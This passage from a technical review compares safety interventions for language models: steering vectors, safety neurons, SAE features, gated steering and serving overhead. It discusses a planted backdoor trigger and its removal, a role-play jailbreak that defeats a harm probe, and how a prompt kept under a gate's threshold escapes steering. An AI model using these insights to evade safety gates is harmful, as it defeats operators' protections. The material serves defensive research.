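The edited models blocked many more attacks than the undefended ones, with little effect on ordinary replies. The edit was less impressive on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, where a rival method blocked more attacks but greatly reduced quality. Shen and colleagues adjusted α for each model but ran the rival methods at their original settings. They also let three attacks adapt to the defended model while its settings stayed fixed. On Llama-3-8B, the share of attempts blocked rose from 73% to 93% for one attack, 89% to 95% for another and 78% to 91% for the third.

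Shen and colleagues infer that models store safety information in a small share of dimensions. The success of a 5% mask is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the largest entries of almost any vector account for much of its length. If the entries of d followed a normal distribution, the top 5% would hold about 28% of its squared length, and the masked vector would have a cosine of about 0.53 with the original, compared with about 0.22 for a random 5%. So the top 5% should usually beat a random 5%, as Shen and colleagues found, even for a direction spread over the whole stream. They do report that the entries are more uneven than a normal distribution, with a few large values and a long tail.

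They give conflicting accounts of the full vector. In one place they say that editing 5% of dimensions gives almost the same results as editing all of them, and in another that editing all of them sharply lowers the win rate. Both could be true. At the same α, the full vector is a larger push and does more damage. If α were lowered for the full vector until both versions blocked the same share of attacks, the damage might be similar. The main benefit of the mask would then be a smaller push, which an engineer could also get by lowering α.

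### Neurons and heads on the same task

Yu and colleagues compared neurons and heads directly. They gave every unit a switch and trained the switches to find the smallest group responsible for a behaviour. Each switch has a learned number z, which a sigmoid function maps to a value between 0 and 1. The unit's output stays on if that value is above 0.5 and is off otherwise. A step from off to on has no useful slope, so the method computes gradients during training as if the step weren't there. A penalty on the number of units keeps the group small.

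Their clearest test involved a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse any request containing a certain nonsense phrase, then searched for units to switch off. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that still led to the planted refusal, on the fine-tuning dataset and on a new one.

| Units switched off | Trigger still works (%), same / new dataset | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
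|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 100 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| 0.42% of neurons | 0.0 / 0.4 | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| 3.61% of heads | 6.6 / 14.4 | 72.9 | 68.1 |
| 1.37% of heads and 0.59% of neurons | 0.8 / 1.6 | 65.1 | 67.5 |

Switching off neurons removed the backdoor more completely than switching off heads. It reliably stopped the refusal and reduced general ability only slightly, but the resulting replies matched the reference answers less closely than those produced by switching off heads. Yu and colleagues scored this match at 80 for the backdoored model without the trigger. On triggered prompts, switching off neurons gave 53, heads 63, and the mixture 75.

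A low attack rate can again be misleading. When Yu and colleagues trained the switches without the gradient shortcut, the trigger never worked, but the model had also stopped functioning and scored 0% on GSM8K.

A backdoor may be an unusually favourable case, because a short round of fine-tuning added it and probably changed little else. Ordinary refusals seem harder to separate from the rest of the model. Switching off the neurons that Yu and colleagues linked to refusals lowered MMLU scores by 5.5 points, and switching off the heads lowered them by 10.4. The smaller drop favours neurons, but neither group is used only for refusals. These experiments switched units off, so they don't show whether turning the same units up would produce more precise refusals.

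### Why the counts of safety neurons differ

Researchers disagree by a factor of ten or more about how many neurons a model uses for safety. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the share below 1%, and at 0.1% in one comparison, against 3%, 5% and almost 10% in earlier studies. The 5% figure comes from *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the Chen and colleagues who trained blocks of layers to reduce over-refusal.

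| Study | What counts as a neuron | How a neuron qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A row or column of any weight matrix | Removing it changes the layer's output on every harmful prompt | 0.1% to under 1% |
| Pan and colleagues | A hidden unit of an MLP block | It has one of the top 500 to 2,000 scores | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Any output of a matrix multiplication followed by a non-linear function | The trained switches select it | 0.3% to 0.8% |
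| Chu and colleagues | A hidden unit of an MLP block | Its output is among the 1% most aligned with the refusal direction | 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | A hidden unit of an MLP block | Its activation changed most during safety training | 2.9% to 5.7% |

The studies disagree partly because they count different neurons. Zhao and colleagues include the attention blocks and find 77% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety neurons there. A study restricted to MLP blocks misses those neurons, and its percentage is out of a different total.

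The studies also used different tests. Chen and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and looked for enough neurons to reproduce the training's effect. They ran both models side by side and, at every token, copied the selected neurons' activations from the safer model into the other one. Copying about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the safety improvement, while copying 20,000 random neurons had no effect. Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons whose removal affects safety. A removal test should give a lower count, because interrupting a process at one essential step takes fewer neurons than reproducing the whole process.

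Some of the counts reflect the researchers' choices. Pan and colleagues decided how many neurons to use, and Chu and colleagues cut their list at 1%. In both cases the score falls gradually from one neuron to the next, so no natural boundary separates safety neurons from the others.

The groups of safety neurons also overlap with those used for other abilities. Pan and colleagues found 64 to 104 neurons on both their safety and utility lists. Chen and colleagues found that the key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap significantly but need different activations for each purpose. Giving them the activations for helpfulness made the model less safe, and giving them the activations for safety made it less helpful. Targeting single neurons doesn't remove this conflict where the two behaviours need different activations of the same neuron.

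Whatever the right count, a safety behaviour that rests on few units is also easier to disable.

### The cost of finding units, and how long a selection lasts

Testing neurons one by one is impractical. Removing each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons in turn and running 100 prompts each time would take about 46 million passes through the model, or more than ten days at 50 passes per second.

Every method therefore takes a shortcut. AUSteer scores all its candidates with one pass per example, which takes about 15 minutes on an H100 for all seven tasks. Pan and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effect of many neurons at once. Zhao and colleagues test removals in parallel, with an approximation for the attention blocks. Yu and colleagues train their switches on 100 examples for 100 rounds. Chen and colleagues' method needs a version of the model from before its safety training, which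 an operator who downloads a finished chat model may not have.

Once the units are found, the strength of the intervention, α, also needs tuning. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the usable range of α was −0.6 to 0.6 for Llama-3-8B and −12 to 16 for Gemma-2-9B. In the AUSteer experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a search on 100 examples came close to a full search, with an average accuracy of 61.0% compared with 61.3%.

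A method can select the same neurons each time even if those neurons matter only for some inputs. Chen and colleagues report that their method finds essentially the same neurons in repeated random trials. But Zhao and colleagues searched separately in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese and found that the safety neurons for two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. A homework service that selected its neurons with English prompts might therefore give much weaker protection to pupils who write in Thai.

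Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the new training data is harmless. When Zhao and colleagues trained two models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 41% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 36% to 79% for Mistral-7B. They suspect that the training altered neurons used for both safety and general processing. To limit this, they first trained the models on refusals, updating only the safety neurons that don't overlap with the general ones. After the same mathematics training, the rates were 26% for Llama and 41% for Mistral. They attribute the remaining harm to a shortage of neurons used only for safety.

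Yu and colleagues protected the units they had found by leaving them out of fine-tuning. Training for helpfulness this way lowered the share of harmless replies on a test of harmful requests from 95% to 94%, while ordinary LoRA training lowered it to 89%.

Besides whether the safety behaviour survives, an operator needs to know whether an old list of neurons still works on an updated model. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that it can. They identified neurons by comparing two fine-tuned versions of a model, and copying activations into the same neurons also made the original base model safer. However, they deliberately used a kind of fine-tuning that only rescales activations, so that each neuron kept its meaning. An update that changes all the weights may change what each neuron does. If the new model is trained from scratch, there is no reason to expect neuron 500 of layer 13 to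 do what it did in the previous release, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

### Learned features

When one neuron serves several purposes, an engineer might look for a better unit than the ones the architecture provides. SAE features are an attempt at this. A typical SAE computes features f from an activation h, then uses them to rebuild an approximation ĥ:

f = max(0, Ah + a),  ĥ = Df + b

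where A, D, a and b come from training, which keeps most features at zero for any one token. The main model never computes f itself, so the service has to run the SAE's first step at every token where it wants to read or change a feature.

The rebuilt activation is never exact. If the service passes ĥ to the next layer in place of h, the model loses whatever the SAE failed to capture, even at tokens where no feature needs changing, and this can reduce its general ability. A safer edit changes only the chosen feature's contribution:

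h′ = h + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)dⱼ

where fⱼ′ is the new value of feature j and dⱼ is its column in D. If a feature for nerve agents is inactive, setting it to zero changes nothing, so most homework questions would pass through untouched. Where it is active, however, the edit adds a multiple of dⱼ, which usually has entries in all 4,096 dimensions. A feature is thus a fine unit of meaning but a coarse unit of activation, and its direction can overlap with other concepts just as a steering vector's can. Raising a refusal feature by a fixed amount at every token is simply steering with dⱼ.

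In tests so far, finer interventions have steered refusals with little extra precision. Joad and colleagues built steering vectors from SAE features, and these affected refusals in much the same way as vectors built from whole activations. Using the SAE vectors to strengthen refusals would therefore probably cause the same wrong refusals of harmless requests.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* compares AUSteer, an ordinary steering vector and STA, which builds a residual-stream vector from selected SAE features. On the toxic-reply test with Gemma-2-9B, STA and AUSteer both scored 99.3% and the ordinary vector scored 98.8%, a difference of about seven of the 1,199 prompts. On the reasoning tasks, STA averaged 81.9%, the ordinary vector 81.1% and AUSteer 84.0%. STA didn't lower the model's average on those tasks, but the team tuned it separately for each one, so the scores don't measure how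 much reasoning ability a model loses when an operator steers it for safety.

This approach is also limited because trained SAEs exist for only a few model families, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. For this reason, the Nanyang team could run STA only on Gemma. For a model without an SAE, an operator would have to train one first.

Even an accurate feature may not separate the requests a safeguard should block from those it should allow. A feature for nerve agents would be active when someone asks how to make them, and also when a student asks how governments came to ban them. Suppressing it would weaken both answers. To separate the two requests, the service needs a unit that tracks what the person wants to do, or a gate that turns on the suppression only for harmful requests.

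## Can an intervention be limited to the requests and tokens that need it?

A nerve-agent feature can't distinguish a weapons request from a history question, but a gate that controls when an edit is applied might, because it can use any information the model has computed about the whole request. Gating limits when an edit is applied, while the previous methods limited which parts of the network it changed. A service could therefore keep a coarse edit, such as a refusal vector for a whole layer, and leave it off for nearly all homework questions.

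### Checking the prompt once

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, describe a method called CAST that uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary refusal vector. The condition vector c represents harmful requests. At an early layer, CAST projects the activation h onto c and measures the cosine similarity between h and its projection:

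s = sim(h, proj꜀h), where proj꜀h = ((c·h) / (c·c)) c

If h = (3, 4, 0) and c = (1, 0, 0), the projection is (3, 0, 0) and s = 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. The projection always lies along c, so s is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to the projection. If s passes a threshold θ, CAST adds αv at later layers, and otherwise it changes nothing.

To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and matched them with as many everyday instructions from Alpaca. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which these averages vary most. They then searched the first half of the layers for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. The search also determined which side of the threshold triggers steering, since harmful prompts don't always have the higher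 similarity. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, CAST checks s at layer 7 and, if it is below 0.048, adds refusal vectors at layer 15 and at layers 17 to 24. The check runs only once, while the model reads the prompt, but the steering continues for the whole reply.

The table gives refusal rates (%) on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new Alpaca instructions. Each cell lists the rates without steering, with constant steering and with CAST.

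| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 / 100 / 91 | 0 / 96 / 2 |
| Danube 3 | 46 / 77 / 70 | 1 / 46 / 2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53 / 93 / 86 | 5 / 90 / 6 |
| Zephyr Beta | 36 / 99 / 88 | 0 / 95 / 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 / 98 / 83 | 1 / 92 / 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 / 84 / 87 | 3 / 81 / 3 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 26 / 99 / 83 | 2 / 99 / 3 |

Constant steering made most of these models useless, and the gate prevented nearly all of that damage. In six models, the gate also produced a refusal rate on harmful requests 7 to 16 points lower than constant steering did. Qwen 1.5 32B refused slightly more often with the gate, perhaps because constant steering disrupted some refusals the model would have made anyway.

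These results probably overstate how well the gate works, because instructions such as naming two countries that use the euro hardly resemble the harmful requests. Lee and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "illegal" and "consequences", so a harmful answer that used either word would have counted as a refusal.

An operator can combine several condition vectors, for example to make the model refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one topic. This worked better when the permitted topic was far in meaning from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions. A rule that permits only chemistry homework would therefore block weapons chemistry least reliably, because that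 topic is closest in meaning.

### Setting the strength at every token

A yes-or-no gate treats a request that barely misses the threshold like one that is nowhere near it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a sliding scale instead. Their method, DSAS, works with any steering edit T and sets its strength separately at each token and layer:

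h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

Here g is a small classifier that outputs a number from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the activation resembles those from undesired text. If T adds αv, the formula simplifies to h + g(h)αv. With α = 4, the intervention adds 3.6v for a token that scores 0.9 and 0.2v for one that scores 0.05.

The classifiers need little data. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained them on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, using each sentence's average activation because individual tokens had no labels. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, the classifier takes about 8,200 operations per token at each layer.

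They compared methods by how toxic the models' continuations of difficult prompts were. For each method, they chose the setting that cut toxicity most without lowering the MMLU score by more than 3% or raising perplexity by more than 5%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores as percentages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
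|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means, constant strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

*AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a transformation of the activation under a null-space constraint, which is meant to make the edit vanish on harmless inputs without a separate gate. According to Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, the number of values it must learn grows with the square of the stream's width. At a width of 4,096 that would be nearly 17 million per layer, compared with about 4,100 for a DSAS classifier, so AlphaSteer can overfit when examples are scarce.

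DSAS lets an operator steer harder for the same loss of ability. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with and without DSAS gave the same MMLU score, 73.0%, but toxicity fell four points further with DSAS. CAST kept the score at 74%, the same as without steering, so an operator who cares most about general ability might still prefer CAST for that model. The study measured toxic text, not refusals.

Selective steering can still damage the text where it acts. In a demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from the topic of bananas. Constant steering turned the opening of a fairy tale into a discussion of programming, while DSAS kept the fairy tale. But when the text concerned what a monkey loves eating, DSAS with the same type of vector avoided bananas by producing nonsense about numbers and text files.

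A gate can also check the steered output. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, compute the next token with and without steering. They accept the steered choice only if

P(steered choice) ≥ β · P(unsteered choice)

where both probabilities come from the unsteered model and β is between 0 and 1. If the steered choice fails, they halve the number of steered layers and try again, and if every attempt fails they use the unsteered output. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, a constant-strength method called SpotLight got the format right 99% of the time but only 38% of the answers. Kang and Kim's method achieved 99% and 87%.

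Their goal was to make models follow instructions, and the rule would work poorly for refusals. Suppose a jailbreak has made a model 90% likely to begin with "Sure" and 2% likely to begin with "Sorry". With β = 0.1, "Sorry" would need a probability of at least 9%, so the rule would reject the refusal just when the service needs it.

### Removing the gate from a narrower edit

How much a gate helps depends on how much harm the edit does without it. Wang and colleagues, who reduce over-refusal by reversing the output of selected attention heads, switch their system on when

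cos(h₁, refusal) − cos(h₁, prompt) > τ

where h₁ is the final-layer activation for the first token of the reply. The formula compares it with the average embedding of common refusal phrases and with the average embedding of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, τ is 0.02.

Wang and colleagues then removed this gate and applied the full system, including the second run under a safety prompt, to every input. Llama-3-8B still answered 99% of the harmless prompts on XSTest and 96% on OKTest. Its safety score on XSTest's harmful prompts fell from 84% to 83%, or about two prompts in 200, and its MMLU score fell from 50% to 48%. (The paper's main results give the same system a much higher MMLU score of 60%.) By contrast, constant steering with a refusal vector made Hermes 2 Pro refuse 92% of ordinary instructions, so a gate could prevent far more damage there. In Wang and colleagues' system, the gate's main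 benefit may be that most requests avoid the second run.

Their gate detects refusals, whether or not they are correct, so it can switch on for a harmful request that the model was about to refuse. In one published example, the model declined to write an attack on Islam, then wrote it once the selected heads were scaled down. Adding the second run restored an answer that rejected the claim.

### Acting before the reply begins

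Timing within a request also matters. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One of them, FlexiDepth, is based on Llama-3-8B and can skip any of layers 17 to 32. On a set of jailbreaks, FlexiDepth gave harmful replies to 42% of requests, compared with 8% for the full model.

Li and Harris then made FlexiDepth run layers that it would have skipped. This restores the model's own computation without adding a steering vector, so it tests when a layer's computation affects safety, not when steering would. Restoring layer 18 while the model read the prompt (prefill) cut harmful replies from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring it only during decoding left the rate at 50.0%, and restoring it in both phases gave 21.9% again. Restoring layer 23 during prefill lowered the rate only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 didn't lower it. These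 percentages would fit a test of just 32 prompts, with harmful replies falling from 16 to 7 for layer 18, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Restoring all the skipped layers gave a similar pattern. The table shows the percentages of harmful replies to jailbreaks and of refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest.

| Skipped layers restored | Harmful replies | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
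| None | 41.7 | 12.0 |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| During decoding | 36.4 | 4.8 |
| In both phases | 7.6 | 7.2 |

Prefill probably matters so much because it produces the reply's first token and the keys and values that all later tokens use. Restoring layers during decoding changes neither. But restoring them only during prefill more than doubled the wrong refusals, and the model did best when both phases ran in full. For steering, this suggests checking the prompt before the reply starts, as CAST does, although a strong refusal vector might still work later.

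Li and Harris also found that a model can detect harm without refusing. A probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive danger score at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. A gate that uses this signal could add a refusal vector to requests that the model detects as harmful but would otherwise answer.

### A worked example with rare harm

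Suppose the student chat service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones, and the model would answer all the harmful ones without intervention. Suppose also that a steering edit, when applied, prevents 90% of harmful answers and spoils 10% of harmless ones, by causing a refusal or making the answer worse. Finally, suppose a gate switches steering on for 85% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones.

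Without the gate, steering spoils 999,000 × 0.10 = 99,900 harmless answers and lets 100 harmful requests through. With the gate, the figures are

spoiled answers = 999,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 2,000

harmful requests answered = 1,000 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.90) = 235

The gate saves about 97,900 harmless answers but lets 135 more harmful requests through, or roughly 725 answers saved for each extra miss. That ratio may be acceptable for requests involving insults but too low for those involving nerve agents.

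At the refusal rates Lee and colleagues measured for Hermes 2 Pro, constant steering would refuse about 917,000 harmless requests in the same traffic and answer 20 harmful ones. CAST would refuse 24,000 harmless requests and answer 167 harmful ones. Without steering, the model would refuse 10,000 and answer 807.

The assumed gate switches on for 850 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so only 4% of the requests it flags are harmful. The harmless ones are unlikely to be typical, because a gate makes most of its mistakes on requests that resemble forbidden ones, and the steering edit probably spoils more of those too. If it spoiled 60% of them instead of 10%, the number of spoiled harmless requests would rise from about 2,000 to about 12,000. That is still far fewer than 99,900, but most of them would come from people with legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, such as pupils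 asking about toxic gases.

### The gate as a point of failure

Gated steering gives an attacker a detector to evade, which constant steering doesn't. A prompt that stays on the safe side of the gate's threshold reaches the unsteered model, however good the steering vector is. A simple detector can be easy to fool. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful, and the best reached an AUC of 0.98. When they put the same role-play jailbreak before each test prompt, the AUC fell to 0.43, worse than chance. The probes hadn't seen jailbreaks in training, so better training data might prevent some of this loss.

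Like a prompt filter, a gate that checks only the prompt also misses replies that turn harmful later. Which error is more dangerous depends on what the gate controls. If a gate for refusal steering stays off when it should switch on, a harmful request may get an answer. With a gate for reducing over-refusal, the dangerous error is switching on when it shouldn't, since staying off only leaves the model's usual refusals in place.

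An operator can adjust a gate without retraining anything, because its threshold is a single number. In the worked example, a looser threshold might catch 97% of harmful requests and flag 10% of harmless ones. It would let through 127 harmful requests instead of 235, but spoil about 10,000 harmless answers instead of 2,000. The operator can also log each score and, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their classifiers, run the gate on live traffic before letting it change any replies.

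Tuning works only if the test data reflects real traffic. Lee and colleagues chose their thresholds to maximise F1 on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On such data, the gate in the worked example would have an F1 score of 0.91. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same gate would score 0.08, because nearly all the requests it flagged would be harmless. Wang and colleagues set their thresholds with only 90 prompts, 30 of each kind, so a single prompt changes a score by more than three points.

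Audits also find wrong activations more easily than missed attacks, as they do for request filters. To guard against misses, an operator could apply a weak push to every request and use the gate only to strengthen it. But if the weak push spoiled only 1% of harmless answers, it would still spoil about 10,000 in a million requests, five times as many as the gated edit in the worked example.

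## How much does each choice slow a serving system?

An intervention runs between the model's own operations at every token it covers, so even a short delay adds up over a long reply. Gating doesn't necessarily remove the delay, because the service still has to check the gate. Most interventions add very little arithmetic, so the delay usually has other causes.

### Counting the operations

Passing one token through Llama-3.1-8B takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations. Adding a vector already scaled to its intended strength to the residual stream at one layer takes 4,096 additions. Scaling 100 individual numbers takes 100 multiplications. Comparing the stream with all 32,768 feature directions of an SAE takes about 2.7 × 10⁸ operations (2 × 4,096 × 32,768).

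| Intervention at one token | Extra operations | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Scale 100 single numbers | 100 | 0.0000006% |
| Add a vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Remove a direction at one layer | 16,384 | 0.0001% |
| Add a vector at all 32 layers | 131,072 | 0.0008% |
| Compute all SAE features at one layer | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 1.7% |

By this count, an operator has no reason to prefer 100 single numbers to a whole layer, because both add a negligible number of operations. Only the SAE adds a noticeable number, though far fewer than a full-size guard model, which doubles the total.

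A student chat service that needs only one feature, such as the one for nerve agents, can often skip most of the SAE's computation. In the simple SAE described earlier, each feature uses only its own row of the matrix A, so the service can compute that feature with a single dot product of about 8,200 operations. Some other SAEs keep only the strongest features at each token, so the service must compute all the features to determine which ones are kept.

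Switching units off saves just as little. One attention head in Llama-3.1-8B has about a million weights of its own in the query and output matrices. Skipping eight heads would save about 17 million operations per token, or 0.1% of the total. It would probably save no time, because the GPU multiplies by the whole matrix in one operation, and setting a head's output to zero doesn't make that operation smaller.

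### Why small edits can still cause delays

During decoding, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory at every step. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which takes 8 milliseconds on a GPU that reads two terabytes per second. A steering vector adds 8 kilobytes to this. The SAE's first matrix adds 268 megabytes, or 1.7%, the same as its share of the arithmetic.

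Launching GPU operations can take longer than running them. In "eager" mode, the CPU launches each operation separately. Suppose each launch takes 40 microseconds, including the surrounding Python code, and each of the 32 layers uses 15 operations. The CPU then takes 480 × 40 microseconds, or 19.2 milliseconds, to launch the operations for one decoding step. If the GPU takes 8 milliseconds to run them, it is idle for more than half of the step.

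A CUDA graph avoids this wait because the GPU replays a whole recorded sequence of operations. But the graph contains only the operations that were present when the engine recorded it. Software that inserts Python code between two layers usually has to give up the graph or split it into pieces. The model then slows down at every layer, even if the code changes only one number at one layer.

Serving engines also merge neighbouring operations into "fused kernels", single GPU programs that keep intermediate values on the chip instead of writing them to memory. If an intervention needs one of these values, the engine must split or replace the kernel. Finally, an intervention's data can leave less memory for the KV cache.

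### Putting the edit inside the graph

ORIGAMI, the serving system built by Blum and colleagues, adds interventions to the model before the engine records its graph. Recording fixes the size and memory address of every value, so each intervention must use fixed-size buffers and can't wait for the CPU. For a conditional refusal, the result of the check at layer 12 stays in GPU memory, where the steering operations at later layers read it.

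ORIGAMI is built on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, and was compared with unmodified vLLM running with CUDA graphs switched on. The test covered nine interventions on models with 8 to 123 billion weights, using two or eight A100 GPUs. Each run sent 250 prompts of 512 tokens at once to keep the engine fully loaded, and each reply was 128 tokens long.

Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. Blum and colleagues call this a harmonic mean, and according to their methods section they averaged throughput relative to the baseline. For losses this small, that gives nearly the same result as an ordinary mean, whereas a harmonic mean of the losses themselves would understate the typical loss.

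Of the nine interventions, removing a refusal direction at every layer slowed serving the most. A probe that reads one layer was among those that slowed it least, and conditional refusal, which writes at about a quarter of the layers, fell in between. So the number of layers affects the slowdown, even though the arithmetic is tiny, because each layer adds operations to the graph. In the example above, two extra operations per layer that take the GPU 5 microseconds each would add 0.32 milliseconds, or 4%, to an 8-millisecond step.

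Differences of a percent or so may have little to do with the intervention. Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some interventions than without them, and Blum and colleagues traced the speedup to a change in how the data lined up in memory.

Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the average inter-token latency by 1.2% in ORIGAMI, 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens. Researchers use the last two frameworks to examine and edit activations. If the unsteered model took 20 milliseconds per token, a 500-token reply would take about 10 seconds without steering or with ORIGAMI, 25 seconds with NNsight and 54 seconds with TransformerLens.

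Throughput fell even more, by 85% to 99.8% across steering and probing in the two frameworks. Slower tokens explain only part of this drop. Even the largest rise in latency, 494%, would cut throughput by only 83% if the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The rest probably comes from handling fewer requests at once. Neither framework was designed as a serving engine, so the comparison measures the slowdown from using research code unchanged in production, not from steering itself.

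### Checking the baseline

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes another steering system built on vLLM and reports larger losses than ORIGAMI's. The tests used a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion weights on one A6000 GPU, with mathematics problems as prompts. The steering vectors were all zeros, so that steering couldn't change the length of the replies. The table gives the loss of throughput (%), calculated from the paper's token rates.

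| Steering | Short replies, one request | Short replies, batch | Long replies, one request | Long replies, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 |
| All 28 layers | 21.3 | 12.3 | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| Three vectors at all 28 layers | 34.4 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 9.4 |

(Short replies have up to 128 tokens and long ones up to 2,048.)

With short replies in a batch, steering one layer slows serving by 10.3%, and steering 27 more adds only two percentage points. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from having the steering software switched on, so steering fewer layers would save little time. EasySteer wraps every layer in extra code when it loads the model, which might explain this fixed slowdown.

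When the engine handles a single request, each additional steered layer slows it further. For short replies, steering one layer lengthens each decoding step by about 1.7 milliseconds and steering all 28 lengthens it by 4.0 milliseconds, so each additional layer adds about 80 microseconds. For long replies, each adds closer to 20 microseconds. A GPU needs far less time than that to add one vector, so most of each layer's added time must come from the surrounding code.

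Xu and colleagues also report that EasySteer is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as two older steering frameworks, pyreft and repeng, when generating long replies in batches. With one request at a time, it is only 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast, so most of its advantage comes from vLLM's batching.

Blum and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns for EasySteer. When they ran four published steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B in EasySteer's eager mode, inter-token latency rose by 148% to 510% and throughput fell by 56% to 82%. With ORIGAMI, the same methods added at most 8% to latency and cut throughput by at most 6%.

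The two sets of results may differ mainly because they compare steering with different baselines. In the earlier example, a step takes 8 milliseconds with a graph and 19.2 without one. If steering means giving up the graph and adds two operations at each of 32 layers, each taking 40 microseconds to launch, the steered step takes 21.8 milliseconds. That is 13% slower than the eager model but 172% slower than the model with a graph, because the second figure includes the slowdown from giving up the graph.

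Xu and colleagues describe their baseline only as native vLLM. Their sample code turns CUDA graphs off, which suggests that the baseline ran without them too. The baseline's speed also suggests this. The unsteered model produced about 68 tokens per second for a single request, or one every 14.8 milliseconds. An A6000, which reads about 768 gigabytes per second, could read the model's roughly 3 gigabytes of weights in about 4 milliseconds. The baseline took more than three times as long per token, probably because the GPU was waiting for the CPU to launch operations.

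The baseline in *ORIGAMI* is also unclear. In an appendix, Blum and colleagues say they measured each system against its own version of vLLM, but in the caption of the figure with the EasySteer results, they say they used ordinary vLLM with CUDA graphs. The second description fits the size of the losses better. An operator whose engine already uses CUDA graphs can expect losses closer to the larger figures if steering forces the engine into eager mode.

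EasySteer has since added a mode that puts simple steering inside the graph, and Blum and colleagues found this mode about as fast as ORIGAMI. For more complex edits, EasySteer splits the graph and runs the steering code between the pieces. The table compares the results on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Software | How the intervention runs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | Inside the graph | Up to 6% |
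| EasySteer, split mode | Between pieces of the graph | Up to 39% |
| EasySteer, eager mode | Without a graph | 56–82% |
| NNsight and TransformerLens | Without a graph | 85–99.8% |

The figures for ORIGAMI and EasySteer's eager mode come from tests of the same four published methods. The others come from simpler tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, how the software runs an edit affects speed much more than how many layers the edit changes.

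### Do smaller edits run faster?

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* reports timings for methods that edit different numbers of activations. The team ran Gemma-2-9B on an H100 GPU, one request at a time, on seven tasks with about 7,100 test samples in total. AUSteer scales at most 100 individual dimensions. SADI and *Inference-Time Intervention* each edit 2 to 64 attention heads, with 256 numbers per head.

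| Method | Seconds per sample | Time for all seven tasks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.45 | 53 min 12 s | – |
| AUSteer | 0.46 | 54 min 41 s | 2.8% |
| SADI | 0.47 | 55 min 5 s | 3.5% |
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | 0.50 | 59 min 29 s | 11.8% |

The team concludes that a smaller edit adds less overhead. The order of the methods fits this claim, but the number of edited values can't explain the differences. Even 64 heads contain only 16,384 values, which a GPU can change almost instantly. SADI and *Inference-Time Intervention* also choose from the same range of heads, yet one adds more than three times as much time as the other. The differences seem more likely to come from how each method's code is written and how many places it interrupts the model.

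AUSteer was also only slightly faster than SADI, by 24 seconds in about 55 minutes. The difference per sample was 0.01 seconds, close to the variation of 0.005 to 0.007 seconds between repeated trials. On a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B, AUSteer raised the time for 500 questions by 3.5%, from 226 to 234 seconds. It used no extra GPU memory in either case.

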